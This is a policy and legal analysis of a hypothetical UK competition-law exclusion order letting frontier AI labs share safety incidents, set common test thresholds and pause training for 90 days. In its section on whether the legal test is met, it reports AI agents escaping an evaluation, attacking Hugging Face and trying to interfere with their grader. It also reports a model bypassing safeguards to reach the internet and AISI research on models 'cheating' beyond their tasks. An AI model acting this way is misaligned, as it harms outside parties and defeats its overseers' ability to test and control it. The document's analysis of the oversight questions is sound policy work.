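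The purpose condition would need more thought, because a shortage of groceries is easy to recognise, while "AI safety" could describe almost anything a lab does, such as making a chatbot more polite. The condition could require that the agreement's purpose is to reduce the risk of a frontier model causing mass casualties or serious damage to essential services, whether because someone misuses the model or because its developer loses control of it.

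*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a broader draft bill by the Law Reform Institute, which would exempt labs from US antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". How much the bill would permit depends on how that phrase is defined. A wide definition is tolerable in a bill about exchanging information, but an order that also allowed a pause should have a narrower one.

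The order should set one purpose and one set of conditions for all the activities it permits. Labs are likely to put incident reports, tests and a pause in the same agreement, and separate conditions like those in the UK Government's dairy order could leave that agreement unprotected.

### Permitted activities

Like the COVID-19 orders, the illustrative order has a closed list of qualifying activities.

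| Level | The labs could agree to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A. Sharing information | Share reports of safety incidents and near misses, details of vulnerabilities, and defences against them | Only what another lab needs to understand or fix the problem |
| B. Common tests and thresholds | Run the same tests for dangerous capabilities, and withhold any model that crosses a threshold until it has specified safeguards | Tests, threshold and safeguards must be in a published document with a fixed date |
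| C. Pacing agreement | Pause further training of any model that has crossed the threshold | No more than 90 days, and no effect on other models |

Felstead, a lawyer who studies antitrust and AI, lists seven forms of cooperation between labs. The table covers most of them but leaves out pooling computing power and building models together. Pooling computing power could help smaller labs run thorough tests. It would also show each lab how much the others could spare, so a cautious minister might leave pooling for a later order.

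The level A entry follows a distinction in a 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. The briefing compares sharing incident reports, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which US regulators have accepted since 2014. It treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and investment in training as much closer to anticompetitive conduct.

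OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simple version of joint testing in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but they tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. An order could remove that fear. Tests on unreleased models would be more useful because the developer could fix any problems before release, but they would also reveal much more about the developer's plans.

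The requirement for a dated document comes from the groceries orders. Both defined "critical worker" by reference to a dated version of government guidance. If an AI order referred to the labs' safety standard "as revised from time to time", the labs could change what the law allowed by editing their own standard. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments objected when a minister could change the effect of an order by notice, and it would have more reason to object if companies could do so. But a fixed document would soon go out of date, and each new threshold would need an amending order.

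The level C entry draws on Felstead's proposal for changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This US statute reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, but does not protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses that labs agree to through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A pause would qualify only if it responded to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability.

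A vague trigger would make the exception hard to police. Felstead cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if the project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "close" or say how anyone would decide that a project was safety-conscious. If an order used similar wording, the labs could decide for themselves when they were allowed to stop competing.

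The pause in the table is also narrower than the one Alaga and Schuett proposed. In their scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, the others must pause work on similar models. Under the illustrative order, a lab pauses a model only if that model has crossed the threshold. This restricts competition less, but a rival just below the threshold could use the 90 days to catch up. The leading lab would therefore have less reason to sign.

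### Information the labs could not share

The groceries orders banned companies from sharing information on costs or pricing. For AI companies, the ban would have to cover at least:

- prices, costs and customers
- release dates and launch plans
- computing budgets and orders for chips
- plans for training runs that are not subject to a pause

Felstead says that sharing projected release dates and pricing plans could weaken rivalry. Computing budgets are on the list because they are a large part of a lab's costs and give rivals an idea of how capable its next model will be.

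If the ban were absolute, the labs could not use level C, because a lab cannot tell others that it has paused a training run without revealing that the run exists. The US joint research statute is more flexible, protecting exchanges about costs, sales, prices and marketing only if the joint project reasonably requires them. An AI order could have a smaller exception, allowing a lab to disclose only that it has paused a model, when the pause began and when it will end. Competitors would still learn that the lab had a model above the threshold.

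The illustrative order also keeps the groceries orders' ban on other restrictions of competition and their 14-day deadline for notifying the minister. The December 2020 order also required companies to describe in the notification the disruption they wanted to prevent. Under the AI order, labs would describe the risk instead, so they would have to explain in writing why they needed to cooperate.

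### Three labs and a 90-day pause

Suppose three labs agree on 10 March to share incident reports, adopt a common test threshold and pause training above that threshold for 90 days. They must notify the minister by 24 March. The template doesn't specify which lab must do this, so one could notify the minister for all three if it named each of them.

If the companies notify on time and keep to the conditions, the order covers all three terms. The list includes a promise to pause any model that crosses the threshold, but not a promise to avoid starting any large training run for 90 days, because that would also stop work on models that had never failed a test.

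Suppose that on 2 April one lab sends the other two the release schedule for its next model. The order does not protect this disclosure, and the recipients could be in breach too if they took the schedule into account in their own plans.

The effect on the rest of the agreement is less clear. If the lab acted on its own initiative, a court could treat the disclosure as a separate concerted practice and leave the notified agreement alone. If exchanging schedules had become a regular part of the labs' safety calls, the agreement itself would restrict competition in a way not on the list. It would then fail a condition of the exclusion, and all three terms, including the incident reports, would lose their protection.

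If the agreement lost its protection, the ordinary Chapter I test would apply to each term, so the terms would not automatically be unlawful. The incident reports might well pass the test, and the common threshold might too. The pause probably would not, which would expose the labs to fines and claims for damages.

The minister could limit the damage by providing that a forbidden disclosure loses protection but the rest of the agreement keeps it, as long as the labs that received the disclosure report it within seven days and do not use it. This would be fairer to labs that never asked for the information, but it would weaken the deterrent, because a lab that leaked its plans would no longer put the whole arrangement at risk.

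Late notification would be more serious, even if the labs had done nothing else wrong. *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* protected an agreement only if the minister received the details within 14 days, and gave the minister no power to excuse a delay. The December order had the same rule. If the labs notified on 27 March, three days late, that rule, read literally, would leave their agreement unprotected from 10 March, not just for the last three days. Some companies appear to have missed the deadline during the pandemic, but no known ruling addresses the consequences.

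The labs could make a new agreement on 30 March and notify it by 13 April. That would probably protect them from 30 March, but not for the previous 20 days. The backdating clause would not cover those days, because it applies only to agreements made before the order came into force. A more forgiving order could protect a late agreement from the day the minister received the notification. Some labs might then wait to see whether anyone was investigating them before notifying.

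Ending the order could also interrupt the pause. Under the original groceries order, a notice could have ended the permitted period no sooner than 28 days after publication. An AI order based on the December version would need a revoking order instead. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy promised that any revocation of the remaining coronavirus orders would take effect at least 28 days after the government laid it before Parliament. If ministers followed that practice for an AI order, the minimum would again be 28 days.

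Whether this cuts the pause short depends on when the pause began:

| Pause begins | 90 days end | Days lost if protection ends on 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 8 June | 0 |
| 31 March | 29 June | 0 |
| 20 April | 19 July | 20 |
| 15 May | 13 August | 45 |

A pause is therefore safe if it starts on the day of the agreement, but may not be if it starts later, when a model crosses the threshold. After 29 June, each lab could still decide alone to continue its pause, but it could no longer rely on the others' promises. The labs would also know the date four weeks in advance, so they could prepare to restart training on that day.

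Even those four weeks are not guaranteed. The 28 days were a promise in an explanatory memorandum, and the December 2020 order doesn't require notice of revocation. A revoking order could let existing pauses finish, but the minister who made the original order could not bind a successor to include that provision, and a minister who revoked the order because the pauses were doing harm would not want to include it.

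### Ending the order and ending a pause

The groceries order of March 2020 had a practical end point. The government revoked it in October, in line with the end of contracts to supply essential groceries to people whom the NHS had advised to stay at home because they were especially vulnerable. AI risk has no comparable end point, because safety work may catch up with one generation of models and then fall behind the next.

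Ministers could make a short order and replace it when it expires. With a six-month limit, a minister would have to be satisfied twice a year that the reasons were still exceptional and compelling, and Parliament could annul each new order. But the short limit would make it difficult for labs to plan, since training and testing a new model can take longer than six months. A lab that doubted the order would be replaced might also rush its work to avoid being behind when it expired.

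Letting a minister turn the permission on when a dangerous model appears and off when the danger has passed could meet the same objection as in the dairy case. The Joint Committee raised that objection in its report of June 2020 against a similar arrangement, in rules that relaxed controls on medicines. It pointed out that ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which does allow this kind of power. That Act is for emergencies, so it would not suit cooperation that the labs wanted to maintain for years.

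The pause needs its own end point, and the published designs differ on when it should end. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds, however long that takes. Felstead wants any protected pause to be time-limited. With a fixed limit, a lab could resume training a model that was still failing its tests. Without one, a pause could last for years if the problem was hard to solve, while customers waited and the labs faced less competition.

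The 90-day limit in the illustration favours competition. The order could allow one extension if the labs notified a new agreement and explained what they had learned and what remained to be fixed. The minister would then have a record of whether the labs were using the time for safety work, but the labs would have an incentive to describe their progress in a way that justified another 90 days.

### Notification and the public register

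The COVID-19 orders let companies cooperate first and notify the government within 14 days. Under the same rule, AI labs could use that time to learn, for example, how a competitor had trained a model to resist attacks. That information would stay useful for much longer than a supermarket's stock levels, and a minister who objected to the agreement could not undo the disclosure.

The order could set different notification rules for the levels. Labs could share incident reports immediately and give notice within 14 days afterwards, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before adopting common thresholds or starting a pause. The minister could use those 14 days to ask the CMA for advice and, if necessary, lay an amending order. No official would have to approve the agreement, so the committee would have less reason to object that the order had handed over a lawmaking power.

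This would delay a pause when it was most urgent. A lab whose model had just shown a dangerous capability could stop training on its own without breaching Chapter I, but for another two weeks it could not be sure that its rivals would stop too. The labs could avoid most of the delay by notifying in advance a standing agreement under which the pause would start automatically when a model crossed the threshold.

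In the United States, companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a proposed agreement before they act on it. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead thinks the risk of the third reply may explain why labs have not asked, since they would have drawn attention to themselves and learned nothing. Even a favourable reply does not prevent the department from suing later.

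The Law Reform Institute's draft would let the US antitrust agencies ask a court, after labs had started to cooperate, to stop anti-competitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. A UK order could attempt something similar by ending protection for any agreement the CMA objected to. This would give the labs less certainty, and the Joint Committee might complain that the CMA was deciding where the law applied.

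The public register creates a different problem, because a notification about AI safety might describe a weakness that the labs had not yet fixed, or a way to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Descriptions of the grocery agreements carried no such risk. The groceries orders let the minister decide the form of the register, so the minister would not have to publish notifications in full. When the government published the notification from Dairy UK (2020), it blacked out individuals' names but left in details of how the survey worked.

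An AI order could divide each notification into a public entry and a confidential annex. The entry would name the labs and give the type of cooperation, the date and the length of any pause. The minister would publish the entry within a few days and the annex once the labs had fixed the weakness. In the meantime, the CMA would have access to both.

Secrecy would make it easier for labs to hide a restriction of competition, because they could label ordinary commercial information a security risk. Outsiders already know little about this kind of cooperation. Felstead found very few public details of how members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under the agreement the Forum announced in March 2025. To prevent abuse, the order could require a reason for each item in the annex and let the minister publish any item that was poorly justified. Officials would need enough technical knowledge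 to judge the reasons.

### Keeping the scheme open to newcomers

The dairy order's rule against deliberately excluding a supplier would not go far enough for AI, because an expensive common test could shut out a start-up even if nobody intended it to. The governance safeguards in the Mondaq briefing are more useful here. They include rules on who may participate and an assessment of whether the cooperation could exclude others, together with narrow scope and independent decision-making. In an order, these could become conditions:

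- Any developer that meets the definition can join on the same terms.
- The labs publish the tests and charge no more than the cost of running them.
- Members do not refuse to deal with a company because it has not joined.

The first condition would make it harder to keep secrets. A company could join mainly to learn about its competitors' weaknesses, and each new member would make a leak more likely. The labs could reserve the most sensitive reports for members that met a security standard, but meeting that standard might cost a small company as much as the tests.

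The minister could go further and withdraw protection if the scheme had the effect of excluding a competitor, whatever the labs intended. This would protect newcomers better, but it would reduce the certainty that is the main benefit of an exclusion order. The labs would have to predict how their tests would affect companies that might not exist yet.

Former US guidelines on cooperation between competitors used a simpler measure, treating joint research as safe if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that this limit would help frontier labs. It would also work against a pause, since those independent developers could continue training while the members waited.

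### Checking that a lab has paused

Shoppers could see whether a supermarket was limiting sales of toilet rolls, but the public cannot see whether a lab has stopped a training run. Each lab in a pause would have a strong incentive to continue training secretly, and would suspect the others of doing so.

The order would help slightly with enforcement by removing the rule that would otherwise make the agreement void. If the labs had drafted the pause as a contract, one of them could ask a UK court to enforce it. But the 90-day pause would probably be over before the court had heard the evidence.

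A better answer is to protect level C only if the labs give an independent evaluator access. This could follow Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Holland & Knight reports that he compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, with broad access to data, processes and staff. An evaluator with similar access could inspect a lab's records of computing use and tell the other labs only whether that lab was keeping the pause.

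This resembles one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor. The auditor tests all their models and tells them when to pause. Felstead warns that under US law this might still count as a joint restriction of output, because one developer's failed test would hold back another developer's products. The developers would have a better defence if the auditor was independent and the tests were objective. A UK order could avoid this dispute by expressly covering these separate agreements. The groceries orders would not have covered them, because they protected only agreements between companies in the trade.

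The evaluator could also keep commercial information from the labs by reporting only anonymous results, much as Dairy UK did with its milk surveys. But anonymity worked much better with 32 dairy processors than it would with three labs. If an evaluator reported that one unnamed model had crossed the threshold, a lab that knew the model was not its own would know it belonged to one of the other two.

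Using evaluators would create other problems. Few organisations have the skills, and one that depended on the labs for its income might be reluctant to accuse them of cheating. An evaluator might also miss training that a lab had moved to another company's data centre. The order could require labs to disclose all the computing power they used, including rented capacity, but only to the evaluator. The evaluator would then have a detailed view of every member's plans, so a leak from it could damage competition more than a leak from any single lab.

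The order would also have to say what happens if a lab cheats. If it protected the labs only while every lab kept the pause, one lab's secret training run could expose the honest labs to fines. A fairer order would require each lab only to give the evaluator access, and would remove protection only from a lab that refused access or deceived the evaluator. The others could then end the pause or continue it without that lab. Either way, the cheating lab might keep the weeks of progress it gained, unless the contract required it to stop training for the same length of time.

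## Whether AI risk is an exceptional and compelling reason

A minister could lawfully make the illustrative order only if satisfied that there were "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" to take the labs' agreement outside the Chapter I prohibition. No court appears to have interpreted those words, and no court challenge to an exclusion order is known, although an unreported or abandoned claim could easily have escaped notice. The best guide is therefore the general law on how courts review ministers' decisions.

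### How a court would review an order

The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears appeals on the merits against regulators' decisions under the Act, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. An opponent of an exclusion order would instead have to ask the High Court for judicial review, which concerns only whether the minister acted lawfully.

The opponent could be a start-up that the labs had shut out of a testing scheme, or a business waiting for a better model. It would have to apply to the court promptly, and within three months. A 90-day pause could still end before the hearing, unless the judge suspended the order in the meantime.

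In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered another power that depended on a minister being "satisfied". The Education Secretary could give a council directions if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably. He directed a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools, and the judges ruled the direction unlawful. They left him to weigh the facts, but said a court could check that the facts existed and that he had asked himself the right question. Lord Diplock added that a minister must take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

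The minister largely decides how much to find out. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought the inquiries sufficient. A minister who relied entirely on the labs might fail even this test, because the labs want the order and the government can get advice from its own AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body that tests frontier models.

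A court can also quash a decision that no reasonable minister could have made, under the test from the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, though challenges on this ground alone rarely succeed. But the meaning of "exceptional" is a question of law, which the court would decide for itself. In *R v Kelly* (1999), a criminal case about automatic life sentences, the Court of Appeal treated "exceptional" as an ordinary English word. An exceptional circumstance "need not be unique, or unprecedented, or very rare", but it cannot be one that people regularly encounter. If a court followed *Kelly*, opponents of an AI order could not win just by showing that other industries also carry catastrophic risks.

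The minister must also use the power for a proper purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the minister refused to refer dairy farmers' complaint about milk prices to a committee. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to further the aims of the Act that gave it to him. Preventing a catastrophe would be a proper purpose under paragraph 7 because public policy includes safety, but shielding a favoured company from foreign rivals would be much harder to defend.

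The judges in *Padfield* were also willing to infer that a minister who gave no reasons for a decision had no good ones, if the facts supported a different decision. A minister would therefore be unwise to keep their reasons secret, even though paragraph 7 allows it.

The minister should also keep a record of contacts with the labs. In a September 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee complained that a former prime ministerial adviser had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency, which she called a clear conflict of interest. The case has no known connection with competition law, but an opponent of an exclusion order would look for similar links between the government and the labs.

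### How far judges defer on security

Courts give ministers the most latitude when a decision involves national security or a prediction. In *Home Secretary v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, the House of Lords held that ministers could act on a risk to national security without proving that the person had already done harm. In *R (Lord Carlile) v Home Secretary* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted the government's forecast of how Iran might react if Britain admitted an Iranian dissident, although nobody could prove the forecast correct.

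This latitude has limits. In the *GCHQ* case of 1984, which concerned a ban on trade unions at an intelligence agency, the House of Lords required the government to produce evidence that security really was its reason for the ban. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Supreme Court quashed orders freezing the assets of suspected terrorists because the orders exceeded the powers in the Act under which ministers had made them.

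Judges reviewing an AI order would probably accept the government's assessment of what a model can do and who might misuse it. They might examine more closely whether an agreement between rivals would reduce the danger, since that depends more on commercial behaviour than on security intelligence. They would interpret paragraph 7 themselves, without deferring to the government.

If the court quashed the exclusion order, the labs would normally lose their protection from the beginning. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have been able to delay a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect. They might do so for labs that had relied on the exclusion order in good faith, but the labs could not count on it.

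### The trade agreement with the EU

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the UK and the EU allows each side to make exemptions from its competition law "in pursuit of legitimate public policy objectives" (Article 359, as reproduced by the law firm Travers Smith). The exemptions must be transparent and proportionate to those objectives. The word "exemptions" probably includes what the Competition Act calls exclusions, because the treaty does not use the Act's terminology.

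AI safety would almost certainly be a legitimate objective, since the preamble published by the Council of the EU lists safety among its examples. Proportionality would be harder to show, because a minister would have to explain why a shorter order, or one covering fewer activities, would not be enough. Transparency would probably require a published order with clear conditions, and a confidential annex to the register would need a good justification.

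A draft of the chapter's enforcement article, hosted by Travers Smith, requires each side to apply its competition law without discriminating by nationality or ownership. If the minister chose the members of a safety scheme and left out a French developer that met the same standards as the American members, the scheme could breach this requirement.

It is uncertain whether these conditions bind a minister in domestic law. Article 5 of the agreement prevents private parties from relying on it directly in national courts. But section 29 of the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 provides that existing domestic law takes effect with whatever modifications are needed to implement the agreement. In *Lipton v BA Cityflyer* (2021), a claim over a cancelled flight, the Court of Appeal treated section 29 as changing domestic law automatically.

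Paragraph 7 is existing domestic law, so a challenger could argue that it now permits only transparent and proportionate orders. The government could reply that paragraph 7 needs no modification because it already lets ministers comply with the agreement. No known ruling settles the point for exclusion orders. The EU could not take the dispute to arbitration, because the agreement's dispute procedure does not cover the competition chapter. A cautious minister would still record why the order was proportionate, which would also help show that it was rational.

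### The case that the test is met

Supporters of an order could begin with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because it harmed an outside company. Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. About 95 per cent of the escaped agents ran an internal OpenAI research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to interfere with the system grading them.

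There were other incidents. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. In September another OpenAI model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

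AISI has independently studied what it calls "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks the testers' rules. According to Mondaq, the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. If so, a lab's tests would become less reliable as the potential harm from cheating grew.

The government's own advisers have since gone further in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which AISI's two directors set out the growing risks. They found that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's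 ability to oversee and control them.

According to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of 2026. AISI fears that labs will produce more code and experiments than people can check, and will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

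The danger must also be a reason to lift the Chapter I prohibition, and the best evidence that it is comes from OpenAI's account of its September pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If each lab would be more careful provided its rivals were too, competition is part of the problem, and competition law makes it harder to solve.

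Wrongly refusing a joint pause could also do more harm than wrongly allowing one. If a minister allowed a pause and the danger proved small, customers would have waited a few months for better models. If the minister refused and a lab lost control of a much more capable system, fines and new laws could not undo the harm. *Rehman* supports this reasoning, since it let ministers act against a security risk before the harm occurred. Ministers also made the fuel order before there was a shortage.

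### The case that it is not

The AISI directors described themselves as "highly uncertain" about their conclusion. Inc. Russia reports that this is partly because shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress and AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the statistics also come from the labs' own internal estimates. This is a particular problem for an exclusion order, because the companies seeking permission to coordinate would have supplied much of the evidence for it.

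The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. The report appeared in February, before the Hugging Face attack, so it understates what is now known about agents escaping from tests. But even after the attack, it is unclear how likely a much larger loss of control is, or whether a slowdown would prevent one.

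Not all of the incidents support coordination between labs. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. Anthropic could correct that mistake on its own, without slowing any model's development.

The same is true of some of the evidence about cyberattacks. In November an attack took services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the government was treating it as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible. Even if AI helped the attackers, they must have used an existing system, so a pause in training more capable ones would not have stopped them. The attack is a better argument for sharing information about defences than for a pause.

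An order also cannot make anyone cooperate. In her September letter, the science committee's chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. If they are not, allowing the labs to make more of them seems a weak response, and the government could impose duties on the labs instead.

### The government's position on AI legislation

Ministers have so far avoided a general AI law. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reports that the legislative programme announced in May had no AI bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question in January, Narayan (2026) wrote that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that existing rules apply to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose. He included competition law among those rules, so an exclusion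 order would suspend part of the system the government said it relied on.

Pressure for one grew after the summer's incidents. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by a system's capacity to damage UK security by overcoming human authorities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

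The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told the labs not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Each lab can follow that instruction on its own, so it does not need an exclusion order to do so.

The firmest plans concerned cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover loss of control and serious incident reporting. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any reporting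 duty might apply only to operators of essential services.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the agreement would be based on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The announcement mentions the cyber bill but no law on frontier AI, and none of the principles limits the pace of development.

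Supporters of an order could quote the prime minister's warning as proof that the government considers the danger exceptional. Opponents could ask why, if the reasons are compelling enough to suspend competition law, the government has not regulated the labs. Amodei prefers regulation, which would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for US legislation would let the government block unsafe models and could impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab used a powerful new model to develop its successor.

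Paragraph 7 does not require ministers to try legislation first, so the option of legislating does not make an order unlawful. A new law could take a year or more, and an order could cover the gap. This argument would be much more convincing if the government had announced a bill. Without one, an order meant to be temporary could become a substitute for regulation, and each renewal would be harder to describe as exceptional.

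Another objection is that ministers have asked the CMA to put economic growth first. The CMA's chief executive responded in a February speech, *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world* (Cardell, 2026), saying the regulator would use competition to serve national priorities, specifically growth and household prosperity. An agreement that delayed productivity gains from better AI models appears to conflict with that policy.

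This objection is weaker than the others. The CMA's priorities do not bind the minister, and the test in paragraph 7 does not mention growth. Cardell also said that security had become more prominent and that competition might not always be the main goal. A minister should consider the harm to growth, but could reasonably decide that safety outweighed it.

### Level A: sharing information

Information-sharing is the easiest level of coordination to defend as proportionate, because it restricts competition least. The evidence for the danger it would address is also the most direct. One lab's agents attacked another company, and other labs then found similar problems in their own tests. Earlier warnings might have prevented some of this.

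The minister would find it hard to show that the Chapter I prohibition hinders information sharing between the labs. If they can already share most of this information lawfully, there is little reason to exclude their agreements from the prohibition, let alone a compelling one. The minister would need examples of useful warnings that a lab had withheld or delayed on legal advice, and the CMA's view of whether that advice was right. The minister should also explain why the labs could not send the information through AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

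With such examples, the minister would probably win in court. The case for an order would weaken if the cyber bill required AI developers to report incidents to the government, which could pass on the warnings itself.

### Level B: common tests and thresholds

The argument about competitive pressure is strong at this level. A lab that withholds a dangerous model can lose customers to a rival with a lower standard, and a common threshold would reduce that disadvantage. The labs would still compete to build models that met the threshold, so customers would lose less than under a pacing agreement.

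But the labs may not need to agree the standards among themselves. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, managing risk and making automated research more transparent. If each lab adopted them independently, much of the competition problem would disappear. The minister would need evidence that independent adoption had failed or would fail, for example because no lab would commit until it knew the others had.

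The minister would also need to know that the tests measured danger. OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. A minister who approved a threshold on this basis, without advice from AISI, would struggle to show that they had made reasonable inquiries.

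An order for level B could probably meet the test if AISI checked the measurements and the CMA examined the effect on smaller developers. The current evidence is not yet enough, but officials could obtain the rest within months.

### Level C: a pacing agreement

The labs clearly face a legal obstacle at level C, and the possible benefit is the largest of the three levels, but the evidence that a pacing agreement would deliver that benefit is the weakest. A minister would need to show that the speed of development was causing the danger, that the labs would use the extra time to reduce it, and that developers outside the agreement would not overtake them.

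AISI's letter helps with the first point, since the directors fear that capabilities will outpace oversight. For the second, the labs' recent decisions to slow down unilaterally could provide evidence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks. It also reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic describes this waiting period as experimental. If AISI could inspect the safety work Anthropic did in that time, a minister would not have to rely on the company's promise.

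These decisions also help opponents of an order, who could say that labs are already slowing down without one. Supporters could reply that six weeks is short and that a lab may not repeat the delay if its rivals catch up. The minister would need evidence of how much longer the labs would pause together than alone. For the third point, the minister would also need an estimate of how far behind the outside developers were.

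The minister should have the following evidence on file before making an order. An order that covers a higher level would also require the evidence for the levels below it.

| Level | Evidence about the danger | Evidence about the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A. Sharing information | Incidents that an earlier warning could have prevented | Warnings that labs withheld on legal advice, and the CMA's view of that advice |
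| B. Common tests and thresholds | AISI's assessment of which capabilities are dangerous and whether the tests detect them | Why separate adoption of a public standard is not enough, and the effect on smaller developers |
| C. Pacing agreement | AISI's advice that the pace of development is itself causing the danger | What labs achieved in earlier pauses, the likely response of outside developers, the cost to UK customers, and why legislation cannot come first |

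The public evidence supports a level C order only for a pause of fixed length that begins when a particular model reaches a dangerous threshold. For such a pause, the minister could connect the restriction to a specific risk and explain why it had to last for, say, 90 days. A general agreement to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to justify, because the minister could not say how much slowing was enough.

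A court might still uphold a broader order, since it would ask only whether a reasonable minister could have been satisfied that the reasons for it were exceptional and compelling. The outcome would depend heavily on AISI's advice. The institute has warned about the pace of AI development, but it is not known to have recommended that the labs slow down together. A challenge would be difficult to win if AISI did recommend this. If it instead advised that better security at each lab would be enough, a minister who made the order anyway would need a strong explanation for disagreeing.

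## Whether AI companies need an exclusion and who would gain from one

A minister considering an exclusion order would face two objections that critics have already made to the antitrust waiver in the United States. One is that competition law already lets AI labs cooperate on safety, so they need no special protection. The other is that protection would help the largest labs keep competitors out. Most of this debate concerns American law, and only some of it applies in the UK.

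### Whether existing law is enough

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work" (quoted by Mondaq). He also thinks AI companies can make safe products without coordinating.

Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested in September 2026 that existing law leaves enough room. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

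Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition enforcer, argued instead that existing laws could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI companies have no exemption from them. Her argument supports holding each lab responsible for its own models, but it does not settle whether several labs may agree on a common test.

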